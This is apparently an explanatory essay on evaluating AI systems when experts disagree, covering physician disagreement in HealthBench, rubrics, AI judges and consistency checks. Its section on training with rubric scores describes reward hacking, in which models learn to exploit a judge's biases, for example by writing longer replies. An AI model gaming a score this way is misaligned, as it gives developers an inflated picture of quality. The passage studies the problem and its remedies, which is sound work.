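When experts disagree, an AI system cannot agree with all of them. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of AI replies to health questions, includes doctors' verdicts on whether a reply meets a particular criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 doctors on 29,511 combinations of a reply and a criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be about 65%. That makes kappa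 roughly 0.37, almost the same as in the first example above.

Differences between doctors, such as how strict they are, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors reduced the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as noise in the doctors' judgements, but some of it must come from differences between replies, because some replies meet a criterion that others miss. The rate at which pairs of doctors disagreed suggests that these differences make up about a quarter of the remainder.

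The doctors disagreed more often when a question was ambiguous or left out relevant information. They disagreed on 28.0% of verdicts in those cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain. The last figure may be low because doctors who agree that nobody knows the answer can also agree that a good reply should admit it.

Better-written questions would therefore remove some disagreement, but this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. About 94% of the combinations had just two doctors, and no doctor judged the same one twice, so the data cannot separate considered differences of opinion from carelessness or a change of mind. Changes of mind can be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

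Other disagreements come from different ideas of good care. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute session to practise using the scales, the psychiatrists separately rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Their agreement on each quality, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

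In interviews, one psychiatrist cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third emphasised the person's culture and circumstances. They differed most over how clearly a reply set out the limits of AI. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies the first psychiatrist scored 4, the third scored 163 as 2, so averaging their scores would give those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist would defend.

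A common remedy is adjudication, in which experts discuss a case until they settle on one answer. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer discussion might only have made them conform. They also understood the scales but disagreed about what an AI system should do for its users. Discussion can uncover the right answer only if there is one. Latent-truth models, which infer each expert's accuracy from patterns of agreement, also work only if a right answer exists.

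These reasons are persuasive for the dispute about reminders. If a panel agreed to require a reminder in every reply, its scores would match, but the psychiatrists could still disagree about whether the rule was good. Part of that dispute is factual, though, because researchers could test whether a reminder makes people more likely to see a doctor or to close the chat. Some of the other disagreement may have come from missing information, as in HealthBench. One psychiatrist said raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply, and may imagine different people.

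With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, it is also hard to tell whether differences in the scores reflect clinical philosophy or one person's habits. The harm scores are also reported inconsistently. The paper describes 5 as the best score on its scales, but the results section reports higher harm scores as more harmful. It is therefore unclear whether the third psychiatrist, who gave the highest harm scores, thought the replies were unusually dangerous or unusually safe.

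### When the majority is narrow

Disagreement among experts can also make a weak AI system look as good as a doctor. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a biased coin. If the reference standard is a panel's majority view, and a share p of the panel holds that view in each case, another expert with similar training should match it with probability p. Over N cases, the expert's expected accuracy is p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N).

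If p, the share of doctors who hold the majority view, is 0.6 in every case, another doctor will match that view in about 60% of 100 cases, give or take 5 percentage points, and has almost no chance of reaching 80%. Someone who answers yes or no at random will score about 50%. As p approaches 0.5, the doctor's expected score falls to that of the random guesser. If p is 0.9, the doctor should score about 90% and the guesser still about 50%.

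Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays. The majority view of five radiologists was the reference standard, and the researchers compared it with the answers of three other radiologists and several AI models. These are the results for whether an X-ray showed a support device:

| Agreement among the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
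|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

Google's Gemini 3 was 26 percentage points behind the radiologists on undisputed X-rays, but only 5 points behind on the most disputed ones. A hospital that tested the model only on disputed X-rays could have concluded that it was nearly as good as the hospital's own staff. Google has since released a stronger model, but the same mistake is possible with any system.

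Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is a good way to find out whether a system is competent, but doctors probably need the least help with the cases they all agree on. When radiologists split three to two, a system that agrees with the minority may be right. A later scan might settle the question, but asking more radiologists would not.

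### Script concordance tests

Some medical educators use disagreement among experts when marking tests. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives guidelines for tests of reasoning about uncertain cases. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds new information. The candidate judges how this information affects the suggestion, often on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

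For example, a patient has chest pain, and the suggested diagnosis is a heart attack. The new information is that the pain gets worse when the doctor presses on the chest. Suppose six of the ten experts on a panel answer −1, three answer 0 and one answers −2. In the usual scoring method, the credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. A candidate therefore earns 1 point for −1, 0.5 for 0, about 0.17 for −2 and nothing for +1 or +2.

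The experts would average only about 0.77 on this question (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17). A score of 70% can therefore be close to an expert's, although it would be mediocre in an ordinary exam.

PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 such questions and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. Models trained for reasoning matched or beat the students on several tests, but did not do as well as senior residents or attending physicians. These models chose the ends of the scale too often. McCoy also found that models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's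 *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

The scoring also has weaknesses. If panel members seldom choose −2 or +2, a candidate can gain points just by avoiding those answers. If they underestimate the importance of a symptom, a model that judges it correctly loses points. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) points out that different scoring methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

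Many of the questions also have factual answers. For example, researchers could use patient records to find out how much less likely a heart attack is when pressing on the chest makes the pain worse, then check both the panel's and the candidate's answers against the result. But when the question is whether a treatment is worth its side effects, the experts' votes may partly reflect their own priorities, and researchers cannot use records to decide whose priorities should count.

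Doctors do not always outperform language models on other tests. In an emergency-room experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a language model scored 67% when patients first arrived, compared with 50–55% for two attending physicians. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd notes that the difference was no longer statistically significant by the time the patients had full test results. The two studies used different cases and kinds of question, so their scores are not directly comparable. But a model could be better than a doctor at naming a disease and still be worse at predicting how other doctors will vote.

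### The regress argument

Some critics think agreement with people can never show what buyers of AI systems most want to know. Blunt (2025), in *Golem.AI*, starts from what Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch called the experimenter's regress, a problem in science they popularised in their book *The Golem* (1993). Scientists can tell that a new detector works only if it gives the correct result, but they may not know the correct result until they have a working detector.

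Blunt finds a similar circle in AI systems for hiring, lending and sentencing. Developers train a system on past human decisions and then test whether it predicts other human decisions. If loan officers discriminated against some applicants, a system that discriminates in the same way will do well on the test. Developers who want to improve on human decisions face a harder problem, which Blunt's argument sets out roughly as follows:

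1. Agreement with human decisions cannot show that a system decides better than people.
2. For most complex decisions, there is no other standard.
3. So nobody can show that a system decides better than people, and users have to trust its developers.

The first premise is sound. A perfect copy of human decisions would score 100%, so any improvement on them would lower the score. Blunt considers training a system on the decisions of people who took particular care, then using it wherever people are in a hurry. This could be useful, but someone would still have to show that the careful decisions were better.

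The second premise is too broad. Blunt limits it to cases in which even long-term follow-up cannot establish the facts, but follow-up can establish many of the facts in Blunt's own examples. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, an employer sees how its recruits perform, and a hospital knows which patients survive. None of them sees what would have happened if it had decided differently, but a randomised trial like the one in the Wisconsin court can still show whether decisions improved on average.

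Evaluators can also show an improvement without a complete standard. In the flood example, any evacuation order that does not put West last is a mistake, whatever weights the coordinator prefers. A system is better than people if it makes fewer such mistakes and its other decisions are no worse, but the second condition is difficult to show.

Scientists can sometimes escape the experimenter's regress by testing an instrument where they know the answer. They can check a thermometer in melting ice before using it somewhere nobody has measured. A hospital can test a mammogram tool on patients who have had a biopsy and then use it on others. This works only if the tool performs about as well on both groups. Patients who had a biopsy probably had more suspicious mammograms, so the hospital would also need to follow up some patients whose mammograms looked normal.

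The second premise is most convincing when people have to choose between different goods, such as mercy and deterrence in a criminal sentence. Follow-up can show how many people reoffend after a short sentence, but not how much mercy they deserved. If no fact makes one balance correct, the claim that a system strikes a "better" balance than judges is incomplete without saying whose priorities the system should follow. A court could state its priorities and test whether the system follows them.

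Blunt thinks such systems need public scrutiny and democratic oversight because they embody values that people can reasonably dispute. Past sentences can help the public see which priorities judges have applied, but voters may want the courts to apply different ones.

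## Scoring by written criteria and by AI judges

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. A court has begun to use one when it writes down its priorities and tests a system against them. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and AI developers use them to score answers to medical and legal questions. A rubric replaces one contested verdict, such as whether an evacuation plan is good, with several narrower ones that people can check separately.

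Suppose emergency staff score two AI-written plans on four criteria, giving 1 if a plan meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every district a place in the order | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses only roads that should stay dry | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Names a source for each forecast | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Says how people who cannot walk will leave | 2 | 1 | 0 |

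If criterion k has weight w(k) and the plan scores s(k) on it, the weighted average is

S = Σ w(k)·s(k) / Σ w(k)

Plan 1 scores (2 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.6 and Plan 2 scores (2 + 4) / 10 = 0.6. Plan 1 would send people down a road that is about to flood, but it ties with Plan 2 because good marks on minor criteria can make up for failing a vital one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by labelling some criteria essential. A reply scores zero overall if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If dry roads are labelled essential, Plan 1 drops to 0 and Plan 2 still scores 0.6.

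Rubrics are most useful for catching omissions, unsafe advice and unsupported claims. A rater with no view on which district should come first can still see that Plan 2 leaves out people who cannot walk. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), calls such yes-or-no criteria "atomic" and contrasts them with "analytic" rubrics, in which raters grade several qualities on a scale. Raters can still disagree on narrow yes-or-no questions, as the doctors in HealthBench did on more than a fifth of their verdicts.

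### Who chooses the criteria

None of the four criteria settles which district should come first. Staff could add "puts the hospital district first" as a criterion. Everyone could then see the priority, and raters would agree on whether a plan followed it. A coordinator who wants to start with the largest district would still object, but to whoever wrote the criterion rather than to the rater.

The weights also express priorities. If staff raise the weight on sources from 2 to 3, Plan 1 wins by 0.64 to 0.55. If they instead raise the weight on dry roads from 4 to 5, Plan 2 wins by the same margin. Staff can also change the result by adding a criterion, even if they leave the existing weights alone. Suppose they add one, also with weight 2, that each forecast must carry a date, and Plan 1 meets it because its dates were copied along with its sources. Plan 1 then leads by 0.67 to 0.5, because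 paperwork now counts twice. Staff can test for this by varying the weights and merging similar criteria, as they would with the table of flooded districts.

A rubric also gives no credit for anything its author did not think of. If a plan includes a warning that the flood will reach a chemical works, and no criterion covers chemical works, the warning adds nothing to its score. Raters therefore need somewhere to report what the criteria leave out.

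### Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer

Chen and colleagues separate criteria for the final output from criteria for the process that led to it. For example, "Puts the hospital district first" is an output criterion, while "Compares at least two orders and explains the choice" is a process criterion. Process criteria can reveal when a correct answer was reached through faulty logic. They also suit judgement calls, because two coordinators can both meet them and still choose different orders.

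US intelligence agencies use written criteria to judge reports whose truth may never be known. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, several inquiries put most of the blame on the intelligence agencies. The reforms that followed included Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis. These include considering alternatives, arguing clearly and logically, and explaining any change from earlier judgements. Evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard, according to the National Intelligence University (2024).

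One of the standards is that a report should make accurate judgements. Because this standard concerns the conclusion, a rater can seldom apply it on the day a report on a foreign leader's intentions comes out. The rater can, however, check immediately whether the report considered a second explanation.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* sets out three assumptions behind the standards: raters can apply them consistently, they capture the main elements of good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. An experiment published in 2019 tested the first assumption. Fifteen people used a rubric based on the directive to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Although they had received general training and calibrated their scoring beforehand, individual raters' scores had poor reliability. The average scores of groups had good to excellent reliability. The researchers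 advised using at least three raters per report, since real problems would be harder than the invented ones.

Averaging helps because one rater's slips tend to cancel another's. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores (the share of the variation that comes from real differences between reports), the average of k independent raters has reliability

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r is 0.3, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.81. High reliability means that another ten raters from the same background would give similar averages, not that the averages are right. A stable average can also hide a dispute like the one between the psychiatrists who scored mental health replies.

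The formula also assumes that raters work separately. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (Van Gelder, 2019) describes the official procedure, in which two raters discuss a report and agree on its scores, and a third checks the result. The raters also write comments to explain their scores. If each rater recorded a score before the discussion, the agency could tell whether the discussion had corrected a misreading or only made the raters conform.

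Even perfectly consistent ratings would leave the other two assumptions untested. An agency could test whether good reasoning leads to accurate judgements by grading reports that contain probability forecasts and comparing the grades with the forecasts' Brier scores once the outcomes are known. This would work only for questions that are eventually resolved, and the agency would have to assume that the result also held for other questions.

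The standards may be weaker evidence when an AI system writes the report. A human analyst who describes three alternatives has probably spent some time thinking about them. A language model can produce a section headed "Alternatives" in seconds, and a rater who sees only the text cannot tell whether the alternatives affected the conclusion.

### AI judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have an AI judge apply the rubric. The judge receives the question, the criteria, and either one reply to score or two to choose between.

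Developers usually validate an AI judge by having several people rate the same replies, combining each reply's ratings into a single label, often the majority view, and measuring how often the judge matches that label. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that hospitals may rely on a judge's scores to choose a model. The judge therefore has to agree with experts under the conditions in which people will use it, and its agreement may change with the task, prompt or criteria.

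AI judges can agree closely with human reviewers when the task is narrow. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge and physicians each sorted replies to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. The judge's classification matched the physicians' 93.1% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.852.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

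A single label per reply hides the cases in which a careful person would accept either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on its readers' culture, and whether a reply is helpful can depend on how much detail the reader wanted. Most rating tasks still force the rater to choose one answer. Guerdan and colleagues compare these forced choices with "response sets", in which the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply.

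Forced choices lose information. Suppose 30% of raters call a reply harmful and 70% call it harmless. Perhaps 30% are sure it is harmful and the rest are sure it is not. Or perhaps everyone thinks both answers are reasonable, and 30% happened to pick "harmful". Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of raters who would, on careful reflection, accept each possible set of answers. E describes their slips, F describes how they pick one answer when they accept several, and O is the distribution of forced choices that the developer sees. Many different values of θ produce the same O, so the developer cannot determine θ from the forced choices alone.

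This can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Suppose people have rated 100 replies, and a hospital is choosing between two AI judges:

| Replies | Answers people find reasonable | People's forced choice | Judge A's forced choice | Judge B's forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| 30 | Either | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| 50 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

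Judge A agrees with people on all 100 replies and Judge B on only 70, so the usual method picks Judge A. Suppose the hospital wants to hold back any reply that could reasonably count as harmful, so it lets each judge select more than one answer. Judge B selects both answers for the 30 doubtful replies, as people do, while Judge A still selects only "harmless". Judge B finds all 50 replies the hospital wants to hold back, and Judge A finds 20.

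Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 real rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as judges. They measured how well each judge filtered out unwanted replies and how accurately it estimated the frequency of a property. In the worst case, the judge selected using the usual method performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. In some tasks, both methods led to the same judge.

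The raters of these datasets had made only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often the raters would also have accepted another answer. They tried a range of values based on the AI judges' own behaviour. In an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), they asked AI judges whether summaries were fluent. When a judge answered no, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted yes as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. If people vary less than this, the usual method does less harm than the 31% suggests.

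The easiest remedy is to give raters a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, though these may take raters more effort. A developer who already has thousands of forced choices can ask people to rate a small sample both ways and use that sample to correct the rest. In Guerdan and colleagues' tests, a sample of 100 worked almost as well as complete data. A developer who has only forced choices can at least compare the judge with the full spread of people's ratings, not just the majority.

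Response sets also help to distinguish doubt, where one rater accepts both answers, from dispute, where two raters each accept only one answer and choose opposite ones. A hospital might let an AI judge decide doubtful cases either way, but it should find out why people firmly disagree before it automates the disputed ones.

### AI judges and Rwandan clinicians

A study from Rwanda shows that an AI judge can be cheap and consistent but agree little with local experts. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 524 questions that community health workers might ask when they need advice about a patient. Five language models and local clinicians had answered them. Six other clinicians, from a district hospital, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. Two of them scored each reply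 separately, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Five AI judges scored the same replies with the same rubric.

The researchers counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. In the table, the last column shows how much the odds of a higher score rise when a reply is longer by one standard deviation, a typical difference in length:

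| Judge | Criteria matched, of 11 | Main tendency | Effect of length on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed | × 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | × 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 criteria | × 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 criteria | × 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | × 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | | × 1.20 |

The judges had been told in the prompt not to let length affect their scores. The clinicians were also biased, but towards replies that other people had written.

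Even the four matches may overstate the agreement, because the researchers compared average scores. A judge could have the same average as the clinicians while giving 2 to every reply they gave 4 and 4 to every reply they gave 2. Agreement on individual replies was low, with a mean kappa of 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two AI judges.

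When the researchers ran the same judge again on the same replies, kappa averaged 0.90. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found less stable scores across repeated runs in other tasks, so developers should check this for each judge. But a judge can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example if it gives every reply the same score. On the criterion for demographic bias, nearly all the judges gave a perfect 5 to every one of about 3,000 replies, including some that the clinicians had marked down.

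Combining judges helped a little. The best "jury", a weighted average of three models' scores, matched the clinicians on five criteria. It would probably do slightly worse on new replies, because the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores. For four of the five judges, scores also differed more from the clinicians' when the replies were in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, though the change for Gemini was uncertain.

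The clinicians cost $9.17 per reply, and the most expensive AI judge cost about 12 cents. Williams and colleagues suggest that juries could screen out grossly unsuitable models, but think it is too early to stop using human experts.

The Rwandan study contrasts its results with HealthBench, where OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 judged as well as physicians on all 34 criteria it tested. HealthBench has criteria written for each case, such as whether a reply names the right medicine and dose, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. The Rwandan rubric used the same broad questions for every case, with a five-point scale. Writing specific criteria requires experts to spell out what they would look for, so much of their work has moved from scoring replies to writing criteria. Any comparison with human raters should include that work.

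The AI judges in the Rwandan study might also have done better with local treatment guidelines in the prompt, which the researchers deliberately left out, and all five models are now more than a year old. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge may sometimes have disagreed with the clinicians because the judge was right. Researchers could use medical records to test this for a criterion such as likelihood of harm. But clinicians who work nearby are probably better than an AI judge at assessing whether advice suits a Rwandan village.

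### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies to the same request, each reply gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If three replies score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean is 0.6, so training pushes the model away from the first reply and towards the third. In mathematics and programming, a program can score replies by checking the answers. Advice and creative writing have no such check, so developers use an AI judge with a rubric.

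The judge's mistakes matter much more when its scores are used to train a model. Yu and colleagues point out that a judge's errors only add noise to the results when it scores a fixed set of replies, but in training any systematic error becomes an incentive. A model trained with a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave longer replies higher scores in the Rwandan study, would learn to write longer replies. A model trained on the flood rubric could learn to attach a source to every forecast, whether or not the source supports it.

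Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, observed this gap between score and quality when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training score rose steadily to near the maximum. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, compared the trained model's stories with the original model's. The trained model soon won about 55–65% of the comparisons, but its win rate did not consistently improve after that, even as its training score kept rising.

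To address this, the researchers start training with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest, so the model cannot exploit a weakness in any one of them for long. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, also compares stories in pairs instead of scoring each one. With this method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

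Motwani and colleagues also tried the method on health questions, where it raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%. This is weaker evidence than the readers' judgments of the stories, because an AI judge scores HealthBench answers against a rubric. The result shows that training on one set of criteria helped the model meet another set it had not trained on. It does not show whether patients would be better off with the model's advice.

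Yu and colleagues reduce the judge's role by dividing each task into parts that a program can check and parts that it cannot. If a question asks what time a clock in a picture shows, a language model extracts the time from the reply, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not given the correct time, so it cannot copy that time by mistake. An AI judge scores only the remaining parts, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference text. The judge is not given the picture, because it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit a reply that never stated it.

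Across three sets of training data, this method raised the average score on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points compared with training on final answers alone. The gain is small, but splitting the checks between a program and an AI judge is useful for decision support. For example, a program can check whether an evacuation plan uses dry roads, leaving the AI judge to assess whether the plan explains its priorities.

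A high score on a rubric is poor evidence that a system gives good advice if the system was trained to raise that score. Developers should test the system with criteria and judges that were not used in training. People who would rely on the advice should also read some of it without seeing the rubric, since they may notice faults that the rubric omits.

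## Tests that need no reference answer

Evaluators can sometimes test AI systems without writing a rubric or waiting for a trial's outcomes, by comparing answers with one another. They can look for contradictions among one system's answers, or use the pattern of agreement among several systems to estimate how often each is right.

### Contradictory answers

A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions obey a rule that any correct answers would obey. Suppose an AI system gives a river a 30% chance of rising above 4 metres tonight and a 20% chance of rising above 3 metres. The river cannot pass 4 metres without passing 3, so at least one forecast is wrong. A relief coordinator can see this before the water arrives, but cannot tell from the check which forecast to correct.

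Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for systems that outperform the people who would otherwise mark their work. The evaluator needs a relation P between questions x and a relation Q between their correct answers y, such that

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

In the river example, P is that one event includes the other, and Q is that the wider event is at least as likely as the narrower one. If the system's answers violate Q, we know at least one of them is wrong, even without knowing the correct answers.

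The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. People cannot reliably mark its rating of a difficult position. But even a beginner can see that if there are no pawns on the board and no castling is possible, rotating the board does not change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). These are the results for pairs of positions that should have had the same rating, or nearly the same:

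| Pair of positions | Number tested | Ratings more than 0.05 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, before and after rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Before and after the two sides swap positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

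Large contradictions were rare, but a single one could lose a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that reduced its own estimate to 0%. Rare faults are hard to find by random sampling. An algorithm that Fluri and colleagues used to search for contradictory ratings found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

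Consistency checks can also reveal mistakes in judgement calls, provided that people accept the rule being checked. Nobody can look up whether a defendant should have been given bail, but nearly everyone would agree that a worse criminal record should not improve the defendant's chances. In one study, researchers gave the language model GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 defendants, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

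### Forecasts that do not add up

The chances that an event will happen and that it will not must add up to 100%. In the same study, GPT-4's answers missed this total by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's on 52.6%. GPT-4's answers to reworded versions of the same question also differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering reduced the first kind of contradiction from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the second rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

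*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) extended the method to ten rules and tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, by comparing each model's contradictions with its Brier score, which measures forecasting error once the outcomes are known. The most informative rule was that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so a developer who relied on that rule alone could have picked a less accurate model.

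These correlations come from a small group of models and arise partly because stronger models tend to be better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to obey one or two of the rules, the model broke those rules less often, but it did not reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. A forecaster could also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

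If a bookmaker's odds contradict each other, a gambler can place a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used this theorem to test a whole set of forecasts at once. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return the next day would be slightly negative, a 38.33% chance that it would be slightly positive, and an 81.67% chance that it would be one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. At those odds, someone who bought a bet that pays $1 on each of the first two outcomes and sold a bet that pays $1 on the third would make 3.3 cents whatever the share did.

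Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by asking 14 related questions in separate sessions. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar bet for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more consistent models were usually more accurate.

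In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, small changes to the request sometimes had large effects. Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made its forecasts less consistent, and some other remarks increased the guaranteed profit roughly tenfold. Putting all 14 questions in one request almost eliminated the contradictions. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two checks that compared possible outcomes of the same event. Evaluators should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions if that is how people will use the system. When the questions are asked together, the system can make its numbers add up without making them more accurate.

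### Rankings that depend on the list

If an AI system ranks flooded districts by need, the ranking should not depend on the order in which the coordinator typed the districts' names. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning. When options A and B were identical, nine of the models put more than 95% of their probability, on average, on one of the two letters. This does no harm when the options are the same, but it can decide the choice when they are almost equally good.

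AI judges are also sensitive to order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared how judges ranked the same replies with the rubric items in a fixed order and with the order balanced. The top-ranked reply differed in 21–38% of cases, even for the least biased judge. In an experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), position influenced people's choices more than those of most language models. An evaluator can measure the effect by shuffling the list and running the system again.

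Choices between pairs can also go round in a circle. Suppose an AI system prefers North to East, East to South and South to North, and prefers all three to West. No ranking of the districts fits all these choices. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a score for this in 1940:

ζ = 1 − T / T(max)

T is the number of circular triples, and T(max) is the maximum possible with that many options. A score of 1 means there are no circular triples. Four districts make four triples, of which at most two can be circular. One is circular here, so ζ is 0.5.

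A system's preferences can form a circle even when it compares plans carefully. Suppose it prefers whichever of two plans is better on more criteria. Plan X ranks first on speed, second on safety and third on cost; plan Y ranks third, first and second; and plan Z ranks second, third and first. X beats Z on speed and safety, Z beats Y on speed and cost, and Y beats X on safety and cost. Each choice looks reasonable, but a commander cannot use them together to decide which plan to use.

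In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small language models compare pairs of homeless households that needed housing and pairs of emergency patients. They measured how many circles each model's choices formed (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and how similar its final rankings were when they repeated the process with a new sample of pairs. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen had the most in three of them, yet its rankings were the most stable in all four. A hospital that checked only whether the ranking stayed the same could therefore miss many contradictions in the choices behind it. When choices are circular, a patient's place depends partly on the formula used to turn those choices into a ranking.

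Removing an option can also change the order of those that remain. Similarly, when military staff compare plans by adding up ranks, including weak plans can reverse the order of two good ones. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), a Qwen model placed a hand injury above an ear complaint when it ranked ten patients. When it had to choose between just those two, it picked the ear complaint 199 times out of 200, so a nurse who used both results would get opposite advice about the same two patients.

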